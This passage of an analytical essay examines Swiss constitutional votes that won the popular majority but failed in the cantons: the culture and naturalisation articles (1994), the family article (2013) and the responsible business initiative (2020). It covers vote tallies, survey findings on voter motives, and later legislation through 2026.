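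The new article said that the federation and the cantons promote cultural life. Nationalrat und Ständerat's *Bundesbeschluss über einen Kulturförderungsartikel* (1993), the decree that parliament put to the vote, required the federation to pay special attention to less favoured regions and groups. It also allowed federal measures for cultural tasks of national importance and for exchange within Switzerland and abroad. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the federation would help only where cantons, municipalities and private bodies could not manage alone. The text said that the federation "may" help in those cases, so it had no obligation to do so.

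Parliament approved the article by 87 to 27 in the National Council and 27 to 5 in the Council of States. All the large parties supported it except the SVP, whose delegates rejected it by a chance majority, as Menzi (2010) writes in *Volk und Stände im Clinch*. The association of small businesses also opposed it. Opponents warned of unforeseeable costs, and supporters answered that parliament would set the amount each year. Ruth Dreifuss, the minister in charge, said early in the campaign that the article's greatest enemy was indifference.

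The official result was 1,059,025 yes to 1,018,188 no, or 51.0% in favour (Bundesrat, 1994). The cantons split 11 to 12, so the article fell one cantonal vote short. Every French-speaking and multilingual canton accepted it, as did Italian-speaking Ticino, and support reached 68.2% in Geneva. Among the purely German-speaking cantons, only Zurich and the two Basels voted yes. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, 29.6% voted yes. Zug had the closest result of the full cantons that voted no. If 710 voters there had voted yes instead of no, the article would have passed.

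The article won 59% in the seven cantons where most people speak French or Italian and 48% in the other nineteen. The national majority therefore depended on the linguistic minorities, and the German-speaking cantons overruled it.

### Naturalisation, 1994

Foreigners who had grown up in Switzerland had to apply for citizenship by the same ordinary procedure as other foreigners. The government had proposed an easier one in 1983, in an article that also covered refugees and stateless people and set no age limit. About 55% of voters and most cantons rejected it. Some cantons and municipalities then began to ease the requirements for young people as far as their powers allowed.

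The 1994 article was a single sentence requiring the federation to make naturalisation easier for young foreigners raised in Switzerland. A law in preparation to implement it would have applied to people aged 16 to 24 who were born in the country, or who had gone to school there for five years and lived there since arriving. It would have shortened their required period of residence, lowered their fees and made both more uniform across the country. Rielle (2010), in *Die Skepsis der Schweizermacher*, describes the age limit as a response to the defeat of 1983, which analysts had blamed mainly on the lack of such a limit.

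Hardly anyone in national politics opposed the article. The Council of States passed it without a dissenting vote and the National Council by 113 to 19. Employers, unions and churches supported it. A committee of 155 members of parliament, well over half, campaigned for it under six co-presidents, one of them from the SVP. The opposition came from small far-right parties, namely the Swiss Democrats, the Car Party and the Lega from Ticino. They argued that the law was already liberal, since it allowed dual citizenship and counted each year spent in Switzerland between the ages of 10 and 20 as two. They also suspected supporters of using mass naturalisation to break resistance to immigration.

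The article won 52.8% of the vote (1,114,158 to 994,457) but only 10 of the 23 cantonal votes. In the four purely French-speaking cantons (Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Jura), a combined 68% voted yes. About 51% of voters across the German-speaking cantons also voted yes because of support in populous Zurich and Bern, but most of the other German-speaking cantons voted no.

Ticino and Valais, which had accepted the culture article, rejected the naturalisation article, with about 45% voting yes in each. Zug did the reverse, and all the other cantons voted the same way on both. The decisive margins were again narrow, as 1,076 voters in Schaffhausen, Obwalden and Nidwalden could have delivered the two missing cantonal votes.

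### What the voters of 1994 had in mind

Wernli and his colleagues based their analysis on interviews with 1,003 eligible voters in the three weeks after the vote. In the survey, 65% of voters backed the naturalisation article and 60% the culture article, in each case about ten points more than in the actual vote. The researchers think that people interested in politics, who were more likely to vote yes, were also more willing to answer questions. With one exception, the differences between groups are more reliable than the overall levels of support.

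That exception is language, on which the cantonal results are better evidence than the survey. The survey shows no difference between the language regions on naturalisation, but the cantonal results show a large one. The peacekeeping vote suggests why. By the researchers' own comparison, the survey understated support for that law by eight points in French-speaking Switzerland and overstated it by seven in German-speaking Switzerland.

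| Group in the 1994 survey | Culture, yes | Naturalisation, yes |
|---|---|---|
| Large cities | 71% | 73% |
| Small and medium-sized towns | 60% | 68% |
| Countryside | 55% | 54% |
| Social Democrats | 84% | 90% |
| Christian Democrats (CVP, now part of the Centre party) | 69% | 69% |
| FDP | 48% (with the small Liberal party) | 59% |
| SVP | 23% | 29% |
| People who trusted the government | 78% | 86% |
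| People who distrusted it | 40% | 44% |

The figures for the SVP are rough because they come from only about 40 people. Its supporters followed their party's line on culture, but on naturalisation they ignored its more liberal members and voted with the nationalist wing. On naturalisation, 98% of university graduates said yes, compared with 49% of people who had only compulsory schooling. The divisions by education and between town and countryside reinforced each other, because people with little education mostly voted yes in the towns and no in the countryside.

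Distrust of the government had more effect than usual in June 1994. People who distrust it often don't vote, but this time they turned out almost as often as everyone else. Two-thirds of voters gave the same answer on all three proposals, with 39% voting yes each time and 26% voting no. Wernli and colleagues think that the peacekeeping law, which dominated the campaign, influenced how people voted on the other two. If so, some of the no votes on culture and naturalisation were protests against the authorities.

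Few opponents gave federalism as their reason. On culture, 36% of no voters said the article was too expensive, while 11% called culture a matter for the cantons and municipalities and 9% said the federation should not interfere. On naturalisation, 46% of no voters said there were already too many foreigners in Switzerland, which the article would not have changed, since the people it covered already lived there. Too few voters spontaneously mentioned the powers of the cantons for this to be recorded. When the researchers tested the campaign's arguments together, only the one about federal interference did not affect how people voted.

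A common defence of minority vetoes is that a majority that cares little should not override a minority that cares a great deal. Wernli and his colleagues raise this point, citing the American political theorist Robert Dahl. In their survey, 78% of voters who said the naturalisation article mattered a lot to them personally voted yes, compared with 30% of those to whom it mattered little. On culture, the figures were 85% and 25%. The minority that prevailed was thus the less concerned side. This may be partly because people who reject a proposal justify their vote afterwards by calling it unimportant, but the figures do not support the idea that the cantons protected a minority with intense feelings.

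### The people who could not vote

The people with the most at stake in the naturalisation article could not vote on it, because only Swiss citizens vote on federal questions. *Komitee gegründet* (1994), the founding statement of the Schweizerisches Aktionskomitee für die erleichterte Einbürgerung, put the number of foreigners aged 15 to 24 who had grown up in Switzerland at about 140,000, more than the 119,701 votes by which the article won the popular majority. The existing electorate decided who might join it, just as men alone had decided in 1971 whether women could vote.

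The 1994 naturalisation vote is the only one of the ten cantonal defeats that concerned who would become a voter, so it comes closest to the question digital minds would raise. The double majority did nothing for the people outside the electorate and gave existing voters two chances to refuse them. Commentators at the time found it paradoxical that central Switzerland, where few foreigners lived, rejected the article most strongly.

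The defeat limited the cantons too. A member of the National Council had proposed letting willing cantons naturalise long-term residents sooner. The Nationalrat's *Erwerb des Schweizer Bürgerrechts* (1997), a transcript of the debate, records that the National Council voted for this three times and the Council of States refused it three times. The proposal would not have required any canton to change anything, but the Council of States, where small cantons have as many seats as large ones, prevented the willing cantons from going ahead.

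The government made a third attempt on 26 September 2004, with two amendments. One would have set national standards for naturalisation and made it easier for the second generation, meaning foreigners who had spent most of their school years in Switzerland. The other would have given citizenship at birth to children of the third generation if one of their parents had grown up in the country. The SVP, by then the strongest party, opposed both. Easier naturalisation had won a popular majority in 1994, but this time only 43.2% of voters supported the first amendment and 48.4% the second, and neither won a majority of the cantons.

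On 12 February 2017 an article limited to the third generation passed with 60.4% of the vote and 17 of the 23 cantonal votes. It left out automatic citizenship, the most disputed element of the 2004 proposal. Applicants must be under 25, have been born in Switzerland and have gone to school there for at least five years, and one of their grandparents must have had a right of residence. The government estimated that about 25,000 people qualified. Someone who was 16 at the time of the June 1994 vote was nearly 40 when the new article passed, and the second generation, the group covered by the 1994 article, still has to use the ordinary procedure.

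### Culture in the new constitution

The day after the 1994 vote, a member of the National Council submitted a question on whether federal support for culture was now in danger. The federation continued to fund culture. An article on culture then entered the constitution through the total revision of 18 April 1999, which won 59.2% of the popular vote and 13 of the 23 cantonal votes. Like the federal power over weights and measures in the 1874 constitution, the article was not put to a separate vote.

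Unlike the 1994 text, Article 69 of that constitution begins by making culture a matter for the cantons. It then lets the federation support cultural activities of national interest and promote art and music, especially through education. A federal law on the promotion of culture has been in force since 2012. The federation therefore has most of the powers that the cantons had denied it by a single vote.

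### The family article, 2013

In 2007 Norbert Hochreutener, a CVP member of the National Council, proposed a constitutional article to help people combine work and family. His draft listed specific benefits, for instance in taxation and social insurance. A parliamentary committee replaced them with a general duty for the federation and the cantons to help people combine family with work or training. The cantons would provide enough childcare places to meet demand. If the efforts of the cantons and others fell short, the federation could step in.

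That last provision changed the balance of power between the federation and the cantons, and parliament had already narrowed it. The government had wanted a similar reserve power over advance payments of child maintenance, which a canton or municipality makes when a separated parent does not pay. Parliament removed this, although the minister, Alain Berset, lobbied to keep it. It passed the rest by 129 to 57 in the National Council and 28 to 12 in the Council of States (Schweizer 2019, *Familienartikel scheitert am Ständemehr*).

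The SVP, the FDP, a small Christian conservative party and the association of small businesses opposed the article. All the other parties supported it, as did many youth and family organisations and the FDP's own women's section. The SVP sent a special newspaper to every household, warning of "nationalised" children and exploding costs. Supporters argued that the economy needed parents who could work. Neither side spent much on advertising, because a popular initiative against excessive executive pay dominated that Sunday's campaign. The opponents placed their few press advertisements only in French-speaking Switzerland, where the article won by wide margins.

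The article won 54.3% of the vote, but the cantons rejected it by 13 to 10. Support ranged from 79.1% in Geneva to 27.1% in Appenzell Innerrhoden. Most of the close German-speaking cantons voted no, including Bern with 49.4% in favour and Lucerne and Graubünden with 48.8% each. The article would have passed if Bern and either of the other two had voted yes.

*Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 3. März 2013* (Milic and Vatter 2013), a survey of 1,516 eligible voters, found that party preference explained the vote best. The article had the support of 87% of Green voters, 80% of Social Democrats, 61% of CVP supporters, 43% of FDP supporters and 18% of SVP supporters. Among people who wanted a modern Switzerland, 70% supported it, compared with 33% of those attached to tradition. Support also differed between urban and rural cantons, for example 65.0% in Basel-Stadt and 31.8% in Uri,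 but cantonal totals cannot separate the effect of where people live from that of their language or party preference.

Federalism mattered more in 2013 than in 1994. Among people who preferred cantonal solutions, 58% voted no, compared with 37% of those who preferred national ones. Most voters liked the aim of helping parents combine work and family, but many no voters objected to the cost or thought family policy was a matter for the cantons and municipalities. Of the three defeats, the one in 2013 best fits the purpose of the cantonal majority, because voters who agreed with the aim refused to let the federation take it over.

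Turnout probably hurt the article as well. Milic and Vatter report that 41% of CVP supporters voted, below the average, although the idea had come from their party. Turnout was 10% among people aged 18 to 29 and 34% among those in their thirties, the age group to whom the article mattered most. Among people over 70, it was 76%.

### Which cantons voted no

The table gives the yes share in each canton. The 1994 figures come from the official count, and the 2013 figures are provisional ones from Milic and Vatter's report.

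| Canton | Cantonal votes | Culture 1994 | Naturalisation 1994 | Family 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucerne | 1 | 48.5% | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Uri | 1 | 40.4% | 41.7% | 31.8% |
| Schwyz | 1 | 35.7% | 37.6% | 36.9% |
| Obwalden | ½ | 44.6% | 46.1% | 38.0% |
| Nidwalden | ½ | 45.5% | 49.1% | 41.0% |
| Glarus | 1 | 41.5% | 41.2% | 42.6% |
| Schaffhausen | 1 | 41.3% | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Appenzell Ausserrhoden | ½ | 37.0% | 45.7% | 40.6% |
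| Appenzell Innerrhoden | ½ | 29.6% | 32.3% | 27.1% |
| St Gallen | 1 | 41.3% | 43.0% | 42.8% |
| Aargau | 1 | 42.1% | 46.8% | 47.2% |
| Thurgau | 1 | 36.9% | 39.6% | 41.7% |
| Zug | 1 | 47.7% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Solothurn | 1 | 44.6% | 46.0% | 50.4% |
| Bern | 1 | 53.2% | 55.1% | 49.4% |
| Graubünden | 1 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Ticino | 1 | 61.4% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Valais | 1 | 54.2% | 45.2% | 57.6% |
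| Zurich | 1 | 50.7% | 57.0% | 53.6% |
| Basel-Stadt | ½ | 63.4% | 55.5% | 65.0% |
| Basel-Landschaft | ½ | 55.1% | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| Fribourg | 1 | 54.6% | 56.7% | 62.7% |
| Vaud | 1 | 57.1% | 69.0% | 70.7% |
| Neuchâtel | 1 | 58.7% | 66.1% | 69.9% |
| Geneva | 1 | 68.2% | 69.9% | 79.1% |
| Jura | 1 | 64.0% | 61.5% | 70.3% |

Twelve cantons, all German-speaking, rejected all three articles. They cast 28% of the valid ballots on naturalisation in 1994, but together they have 10 cantonal votes, and 11.5 are enough to block an amendment. Each defeat therefore needed only two more cantons. Zug and Solothurn joined them on culture; Solothurn, Ticino and Valais on naturalisation; and Bern, Zug and Graubünden on the family. The twelve include Aargau, which had the fourth-largest electorate in the country.

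Three days after the 2013 vote, Sager and Vatter (2013) wrote in a newspaper article, *Föderalismus contra Demokratie*, that the cantonal majority rule still protects the cantons of the old Sonderbund. That is true of Lucerne, Uri, Schwyz, Obwalden and Nidwalden, which were on the winning side in all three votes, but not of Fribourg, which lost all three. Valais lost on culture and family policy.

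Valais also shows that the rule does not let one canton block a proposal on its own. On the same day in 2013, 80% of voters in Valais rejected a law that limited building land, while every other canton accepted it. The law needed only a popular majority, but Valais could not have stopped it under the double majority either. The defeats also led to several proposals in parliament to weaken the cantonal majority (Bühlmann, Hirter and Schaub 2024, *Vorstösse zur Abschwächung des klassischen Ständemehrs*), but parliament rejected them all.

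### Family policy without an article

In November 2013 voters rejected an SVP initiative for tax deductions for parents who look after their children themselves. Bühlmann reports that six SVP members of cantonal governments, all from cantons that had rejected the family article in March, had criticised the initiative for its cost. On 28 February 2016 a CVP initiative against the higher taxes of some married couples also failed. This time most cantons voted yes, but 50.8% of voters voted no (Sciarini, Feddersen and Lanz, *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 28. Februar 2016*, 2016). The Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote in 2019 because the government had given voters badly wrong figures on the number of couples affected, and the party later withdrew the initiative.

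Meanwhile, federal family policy has grown through ordinary laws. Since 2003 the federation has paid start-up subsidies for new childcare places, under a constitutional article that lets it support measures to protect families. Parliament extended the programme several times after 2013, and in 2018 it added money for cantons that raised their own childcare subsidies. On 27 September 2020, 60.3% of voters approved two weeks of paid paternity leave in an optional referendum. In 2023 the Social Democrats submitted an initiative to cap parents' childcare costs at a tenth of their income, and parliament responded with a bill for a federal childcare allowance.

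The federation can offer the cantons money for childcare, but it still lacks the power that the 2013 article would have given it to step in when a canton provides too few places. The Social Democrats' initiative would change that, but it is a constitutional amendment and so needs the double majority.

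## The responsible business initiative of 2020

Seven years after the family article, the cantons overruled the voters for the tenth time. On 29 November 2020, 50.7% of voters approved the popular initiative "Responsible businesses – protecting human rights and the environment", but the cantons rejected it by 14½ votes to 8½. More than 60 organisations, including aid agencies and human rights and environmental groups, had launched it in April 2015 and handed in 120,418 valid signatures in October 2016.

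The initiative concerned how far Swiss companies are responsible for what happens abroad. Unlike the family article, it would have taken no powers from the cantons, because civil liability law is already federal.

### What a yes would have changed

People harmed by a foreign subsidiary of a Swiss group can already sue the parent company in Switzerland, but they face two obstacles. The Swiss court normally applies the law of the country where the harm occurred. It also treats parent and subsidiary as separate legal persons, so ownership alone does not make the parent liable for the subsidiary's actions.

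The initiative would have added an Article 101a to the constitution. Its first paragraph would have required the federation, in general terms, to strengthen respect for human rights and the environment in business. Atamer and Willi's *Konzernverantwortungsinitiative* (2020), a legal analysis of a possible yes vote, mentions this mandate only in passing. The rest of the article, printed in full in the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «Für verantwortungsvolle Unternehmen»* (2020), contained principles for a law that parliament would then have had to write.

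The initiative would have required companies with their registered office, central administration or main place of business in Switzerland to respect internationally recognised human rights and international environmental standards, both at home and abroad, and to ensure that the companies they controlled did the same. Control would have depended on the facts, so a buyer with enough economic power over a supplier could have counted as controlling it without owning any shares.

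To meet this obligation, companies would have had to identify actual and possible harm, take steps to prevent or end it, and report on what they had done. This due diligence would have covered all business relationships, including those with independent suppliers. The effort required would have depended on the risk, and parliament would have had to consider the needs of small and medium-sized companies with few such risks.

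Liability would have covered fewer companies than due diligence. A company would have been liable for damage caused by the companies it controlled, unless it could prove that it had taken all due care or that the damage would have happened anyway. These rules would have applied even if another country's law would otherwise have governed the case.

Suppose a Swiss company controls a mine abroad, and waste from the mine poisons a village's water. Under the initiative, the villagers would have had to prove the damage, the breach of a recognised standard, the link between the two and the company's control over the mine. The company would then have had to pay unless it proved that it had taken due care. If the mine had belonged to an independent supplier, the company would still have had to investigate the risk and act on it, but this liability rule would not have applied.

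### Parliament's search for a compromise

In September 2017 the government recommended rejecting the initiative and offered no alternative. It accepted the aim but said it expected Swiss companies to respect human rights and environmental standards without an explicit law. It also thought checking a whole value chain was hardly practical, and that Switzerland should regulate only in step with other countries.

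The relevant committees of both chambers nevertheless worked on an indirect counter-proposal, an ordinary law offered as an alternative to an initiative. *Konzernverantwortung* (Strasser 2022) suggests that the initiators' early campaign and good poll results contributed to this. The National Council chose a version covering companies with more than 80 million francs in annual turnover and more than 500 employees. The initiators promised to withdraw their initiative if this version became law.

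The Council of States wanted reporting duties but no liability for parent companies. Karin Keller-Sutter, the FDP minister who had taken over the matter, lobbied for this weaker version. A conciliation conference, the joint committee that meets when the two chambers cannot agree, adopted it. The initiators called it a toothless alibi and did not withdraw their initiative. The Council of States voted 30 to 13 to recommend rejecting the initiative, and the National Council voted 108 to 88.

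The choice between the two versions also determined which majority the liability rule would need. The National Council's version would have put liability in an ordinary law, which needs only a majority of voters if it goes to a referendum, so the 50.7% that the initiative later won would have been enough. Once the chambers dropped liability from the counter-proposal, supporters of the rule could get it only by amending the constitution, which also requires a majority of the cantons.

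The small cantons' extra weight could have affected the result in the Council of States as well as at the ballot box, but the 30 to 13 vote in the Council suggests that the strength of the centre-right parties mattered more there than the small cantons' seats.

### The counter-proposal

The law parliament passed requires large companies of public interest, such as listed companies and banks, to report each year on the environment, social and employee matters, human rights and corruption. It applies to those with at least 500 full-time jobs that also exceed 20 million francs in assets or 40 million in turnover.

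The law requires due diligence on only two subjects. Companies that import or process more than certain quantities of minerals from conflict areas must check the minerals' origin. Companies must also look into child labour in their supply chains, except small firms and those with little risk. The law created no new liability towards people harmed abroad. Companies that report falsely or fail to report face fines of up to 100,000 francs.

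After the vote, SKMR (2020), a Swiss centre of expertise in human rights, explained that this law would take effect unless someone called a referendum against it.

### The campaign and the churches

The parties took the same sides as they had in parliament. The SVP, the FDP and the Christian Democrats recommended a no, though several cantonal branches of the Christian Democrats did not follow the national party. All other parties recommended a yes, as did the unions and environmental groups. The main business associations opposed the initiative, while a committee of entrepreneurs campaigned for it.

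Strasser calls the campaign one of the longest and most intense in recent Swiss history. Supporters began campaigning before parliament's final vote. They relied on volunteers and sent orange flags to many households, which hung them from balconies and windows. They blamed Swiss companies for cases of child labour and environmental damage, and argued that respect for human rights should go without saying.

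The opponents ran a short campaign concentrated on the smaller cantons that matter for the cantonal majority. They warned that the initiative would put Swiss companies at a disadvantage, including small and medium-sized ones. They also said that judging business in other countries by Swiss law was legal imperialism or neocolonialism. They directed this argument at the clause that would have applied the Swiss rules regardless of which country's law normally governed a case. Newspaper advertisements against the initiative clearly outnumbered those in favour, according to a count that Strasser cites.

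The churches' role in the campaign was also disputed. Many parishes supported the initiative, and some hung campaign banners on their church towers. In most cantons the Reformed and Catholic churches are public bodies that can levy taxes, so opponents asked whether they were allowed to take sides in a vote. According to the newspaper article *Das Bundesgericht drückt sich* (2021) ("The Federal Court ducks the question"), many people felt that the churches were dividing voters into good and bad Christians.

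The Young Liberals, the youth organisation of the FDP, were behind five complaints to the Federal Supreme Court about the churches' conduct. In March 2021 the court closed the cases without deciding how far churches may go in a campaign, because the initiative's defeat by the cantons had removed any current interest in a ruling.

The churches probably moved few votes. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse November 2020* (2021), a survey of 3,054 eligible voters that the Federal Chancellery paid for, found that 45% of voters who belonged to a religious community said yes, compared with 62% of those who did not. Reformed church members who attended a service at least once a month were an exception, with 68% in favour, compared with 40% of Catholics who attended as often. The pollsters suspect that the churches influenced the regular Reformed churchgoers, but they may have favoured the initiative before the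 churches campaigned for it.

### The result of 29 November 2020

The official result in Bundesrat (2021) is 1,299,129 yes to 1,261,680 no, a lead of 37,449 votes. Turnout was 47.0%.

Nine cantons voted yes: Jura (68.7%), Neuchâtel (64.6%), Geneva (64.2%), Basel-Stadt (61.9%), Vaud (59.8%), Fribourg (56.6%), Bern (54.6%), Ticino (54.2%) and Zurich (52.8%). Basel-Stadt has half a cantonal vote, so together they had 8½. Zurich's voters approved the initiative although their cantonal government had opposed it and supported the counter-proposal (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich 2020).

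Seventeen cantons voted no. They cast 42% of the valid ballots and have 63% of the cantonal votes. The table lists them by yes share and shows how many no voters in each would have had to vote yes to change the canton's result.

| Canton | Cantonal votes | Yes share | Changed votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel-Landschaft | ½ | 47.5% | 2,091 |
| Schaffhausen | 1 | 47.2% | 916 |
| Glarus | 1 | 47.1% | 305 |
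| Graubünden | 1 | 45.7% | 2,577 |
| Valais | 1 | 44.7% | 5,398 |
| Lucerne | 1 | 44.1% | 7,856 |
| Solothurn | 1 | 43.8% | 5,097 |
| Appenzell Ausserrhoden | ½ | 43.5% | 1,278 |
| Aargau | 1 | 43.1% | 12,926 |
| Thurgau | 1 | 42.4% | 5,840 |
| St Gallen | 1 | 42.3% | 11,340 |
| Uri | 1 | 41.5% | 1,015 |
| Obwalden | ½ | 36.2% | 1,816 |
| Zug | 1 | 35.2% | 6,435 |
| Appenzell Innerrhoden | ½ | 35.0% | 743 |
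| Nidwalden | ½ | 32.2% | 2,816 |
| Schwyz | 1 | 31.6% | 9,224 |

The twelve German-speaking cantons that had rejected the culture and naturalisation proposals in 1994 and the family article in 2013 all voted no again, casting 10 cantonal votes against the initiative. Zug, Solothurn, Valais, Graubünden and Basel-Landschaft cast the other 4½. Bern, which had narrowly rejected the family article, voted yes this time. Solothurn, Valais and Basel-Landschaft had accepted the article but now voted no.

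Strasser mentions that many commodity companies are based in Zug, where only 35% voted yes. Their presence may have influenced the vote there, but Geneva is also home to large commodity traders, and 64% of its voters said yes. In the cities of Bern and Zurich, 75% and 67% voted yes, far more than in their cantons as a whole.

### How many votes were missing

The initiative needed 3½ more cantonal votes to reach 12. It could have won them with as few as 2,979 people voting yes instead of no: 305 in Glarus, 916 in Schaffhausen, 1,015 in Uri and 743 in Appenzell Innerrhoden. That is about one voter in 860 nationwide. To overturn the popular majority, 18,725 people would have had to vote no instead of yes.

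This makes the cantonal result look closer than it was. Uri and Appenzell Innerrhoden clearly rejected the initiative but are on the list because few people live there. About one in seven no voters in Uri and nearly one in four in Appenzell Innerrhoden would have had to change sides.

A more realistic way to reach 12 cantonal votes was to win Basel-Landschaft, Schaffhausen, Glarus and Graubünden, which had the highest yes shares of the cantons that voted no. That would have required 5,889 voters to switch from no to yes, no more than one in twelve no voters in any of the four. If support had risen by the same number of percentage points everywhere, Graubünden would have been the last of the four to vote yes, and the initiative would have needed about 55% of the national vote to reach 12 cantonal votes.

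gfs.bern gives another figure, 8,508 additional yes votes in the cantons with the closest results. It differs for two reasons. An additional yes vote from someone who had stayed at home closes the gap by one, while a changed vote closes it by two. The pollsters also added up the gaps in five cantons, including Appenzell Ausserrhoden, which would have brought the total to 12½ cantonal votes, half a vote more than necessary. Without Appenzell Ausserrhoden, 5,957 additional yes votes would have done it.

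### Two mistakes about the result

The responsible business initiative was only the second popular initiative in more than 125 years to win the people and lose the cantons, after the tenants' initiative of 1955. *Swiss votations on November 29, 2020*, an English summary, calls the result historic for that reason. Some reports treated the result as something that had happened only once before, but eight constitutional amendments proposed by the authorities had also won the people and lost the cantons, most recently the family article. Hartmann (2020) told readers of the tabloid Blick two days after the vote that this had happened more often to the authorities' amendments than to popular initiatives.

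Initiatives rarely fail this way, because most also lose the popular vote. On the same Sunday in 2020, an initiative to ban the financing of arms manufacturers won 42.5% of the popular vote and 3½ cantonal votes.

The other mistake concerns the number of cantons. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Switzerland* (2020), which reproduces a Swissinfo report, correctly states that a majority of the 26 cantons rejected the initiative. The count was 17 to 9, or 14½ to 8½ in cantonal votes. The figure "8 of 26 cantons" fits neither count. It includes the eight full cantons that voted yes and leaves out Basel-Stadt, but the total of 26 counts every half-vote canton as a whole one.

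The two counts are easy to confuse because the Federal Statistical Office (BFS) uses both in its table of the 2020 votes. For September's hunting law, the table gives the number of cantons, 15 in favour and 11 against. For February's ban on discrimination based on sexual orientation, it gives cantonal votes, 20 to 3. Both proposals were laws, so neither count had any legal effect. The hunting law failed because only 48.1% of voters accepted it.

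### Who voted yes, and why

gfs.bern found that political views explained the vote far better than age, sex or religion.

| Group | Yes share |
|---|---|
| Green supporters | 96% |
| Social Democrats | 89% |
| Green Liberals | 63% |
| Christian Democrats | 28% |
| FDP | 19% |
| SVP | 15% |
| Women | 57% |
| Men | 43% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 64% |
| Aged 70 and over | 39% |

The initiative won a popular majority because it had the support of half of the voters who place themselves in the political centre, which is unusual for a left-wing initiative. In the cantons that voted no, the centre-right parties were too strong for that support to produce a majority.

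Turnout also favoured the initiative. Among women aged 18 to 39, 56% voted, compared with 32% of men of the same age. People on the far left had the highest turnout of any political group.

In the survey, 61% of voters said their decision had been clear from the start, and most of them voted yes. Most of those who decided during the campaign or at the last moment voted no. This fits with the opponents' heavy advertising towards the end, but late deciders often turn against initiatives, and the survey cannot show what effect the advertising had in the small cantons.

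People who voted yes most often cited the global responsibility of companies, followed by human rights and Switzerland's role in protecting them. Those who voted no mostly expected problems in putting the initiative into practice or feared damage to the economy. Even among them, most agreed that no company should gain an advantage at the expense of human rights or the environment. Of the voters who said the pandemic had influenced their decision, 38% voted yes, compared with 53% of the others.

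The initiative did not change the powers of the cantons, so gfs.bern unsurprisingly does not list them among the reasons for voting no. In 2013, by contrast, many opponents of the family article objected to federal interference. In 2020 the cantonal majority gave extra weight to an economic and political judgement that happened to be more common in small cantons.

In the survey, yes voters rated the initiative's importance to them personally at an average of 8.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and no voters rated it at 5.9. As in 1994, the side that won with the help of the cantons cared less about the initiative, though some of the gap may again come from people who play down a proposal after rejecting it.

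### Reactions and court cases

The aid organisation terre des hommes schweiz called the 50.7% a historic success for international solidarity. Others on the losing side criticised the cantonal majority. Ronja Jansen, president of the Young Socialists, wrote on Twitter that evening that it belonged on the rubbish heap of history. She told Hartmann that she cared about protecting minorities but found it arbitrary to consider only which canton people belong to. By the next day the left-wing parties had reopened the debate about reforming the rule.

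According to the legal database Omnilex, one voter asked the government of the canton of Zurich to declare the result invalid, arguing that defeating an initiative through the cantonal majority violated equality before the law and the ban on discrimination. The government refused to consider his complaint, saying that it had come too late and concerned more than one canton. He then appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

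In its judgment of 23 March 2021, the court held that the constitution's majority rules bind it, even though the cantonal majority restricts the equal weight of votes. A later ruling quoted by Omnilex concluded that courts cannot in principle review these rules even as a side issue in another case. Changing them therefore requires a constitutional amendment. The government certified the result in April 2021, after the court had dealt with this complaint and six others.

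The opponents of the initiative let the counter-proposal take effect. Nobody called a referendum, and the law came into force in 2022.

### The new initiative

The Coalition for Corporate Responsibility, which had grown out of the 2020 campaign, repeatedly criticised the new law as inadequate. In January 2025 it launched another popular initiative, "For responsible large companies – protecting people and the environment", and submitted it the same year after collecting the signatures in record time. As a concession, the new text covers only large companies, whereas the 2020 text covered companies of every size. It also goes further than the 2020 text in one respect, as it would require large groups to set and follow a path for reducing their CO2 emissions.

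Bundeskanzlei's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Für verantwortungsvolle Grossunternehmen»* (2025) also includes a clause giving parliament two years after a yes vote to pass the necessary law. If parliament misses the deadline, the government must issue the rules itself by ordinance.

In April 2026 the government rejected the new initiative but this time offered its own counter-proposal, a federal law on sustainable corporate governance. The draft had little support. Crucitti (2026), in *Gegenvorschlag zur Konzernverantwortung hat schweren Stand*, reported in July that it did not go far enough for the initiators. Business associations complained that it went beyond EU rules, especially on liability. According to Blick's *Konzernverantwortung*, Justice Minister Beat Jans had to present the bill to his government colleagues twice before they approved it.

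The government sent the revised bill to parliament on 25 November 2026. Its due diligence duties would apply to companies with more than 5,000 full-time jobs and over 1.5 billion francs in worldwide turnover. Bundesrat's *Neues Gesetz für die nachhaltige Unternehmensführung* (2026) puts their number at between 30 and 60. About 110 companies would have to publish sustainability reports, roughly half as many as today, and outside auditors would have to check them. The federal authority that supervises auditors would enforce the due diligence and reporting duties.

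The bill's liability rules are much weaker than those in the 2020 initiative. A person who suffers harm must prove that the company was at fault in breaching its due diligence duties and that the breach caused the damage. The bill excludes the stricter form of liability that would make a company liable for harm caused by others who follow its instructions. But claimants would gain the right to ask a court to make the company disclose internal evidence. The cash article *Bundesrat kommt bei Konzernverantwortung der Wirtschaft entgegen* reports fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and a government estimate that the bill would cost all the companies together at most 15 million francs a year.

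| | 2020 initiative | Law in force since 2022 | Government bill of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Human rights and the environment, all companies | Conflict minerals and child labour only | Human rights and the environment, 30 to 60 companies |
| Liability for harm abroad | Parent liable for controlled companies unless it proves due care | No new rule | Parent liable if the claimant proves its fault |
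| Fines | Left to parliament | Up to 100,000 francs | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Majority needed | Double | Popular, if someone calls a referendum | Popular, if someone calls a referendum |

The bill would introduce a general duty of due diligence six years after the cantons blocked one. The 2020 vote may not be the only cause. The government drafted the bill in response to the new initiative and justifies it by pointing to EU rules that many Swiss corporate groups must follow anyway.

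On the day of the announcement, according to cash's *Kritik am Gegenvorschlag zur Konzernverantwortungsinitiative*, the coalition accused the government of giving in to corporate lobbying, while Swissholdings, an association of large companies, welcomed the lighter checks but feared uncertainty over how courts would apply the liability rule. The FDP called the initiative a job killer and the bill a disastrous signal. The Green Liberals were more favourable because the bill follows EU standards.

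The coalition mainly objects to the thresholds. Its co-director, Seraina Patzen, said in June that only about half a dozen of some 975 commodity traders in Switzerland employ enough people to fall under the bill, according to cash's *Konzernverantwortung*. Glencore does, but Gunvor and IXM in Geneva and IMR in Zug do not.

At the end of 2026 both texts are before parliament. If parliament strengthens the bill enough for the coalition to withdraw its initiative, the new rules will need at most a popular majority. Otherwise the initiative goes to a vote and again needs 12 cantonal votes.

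## Treaties that were put to the cantons

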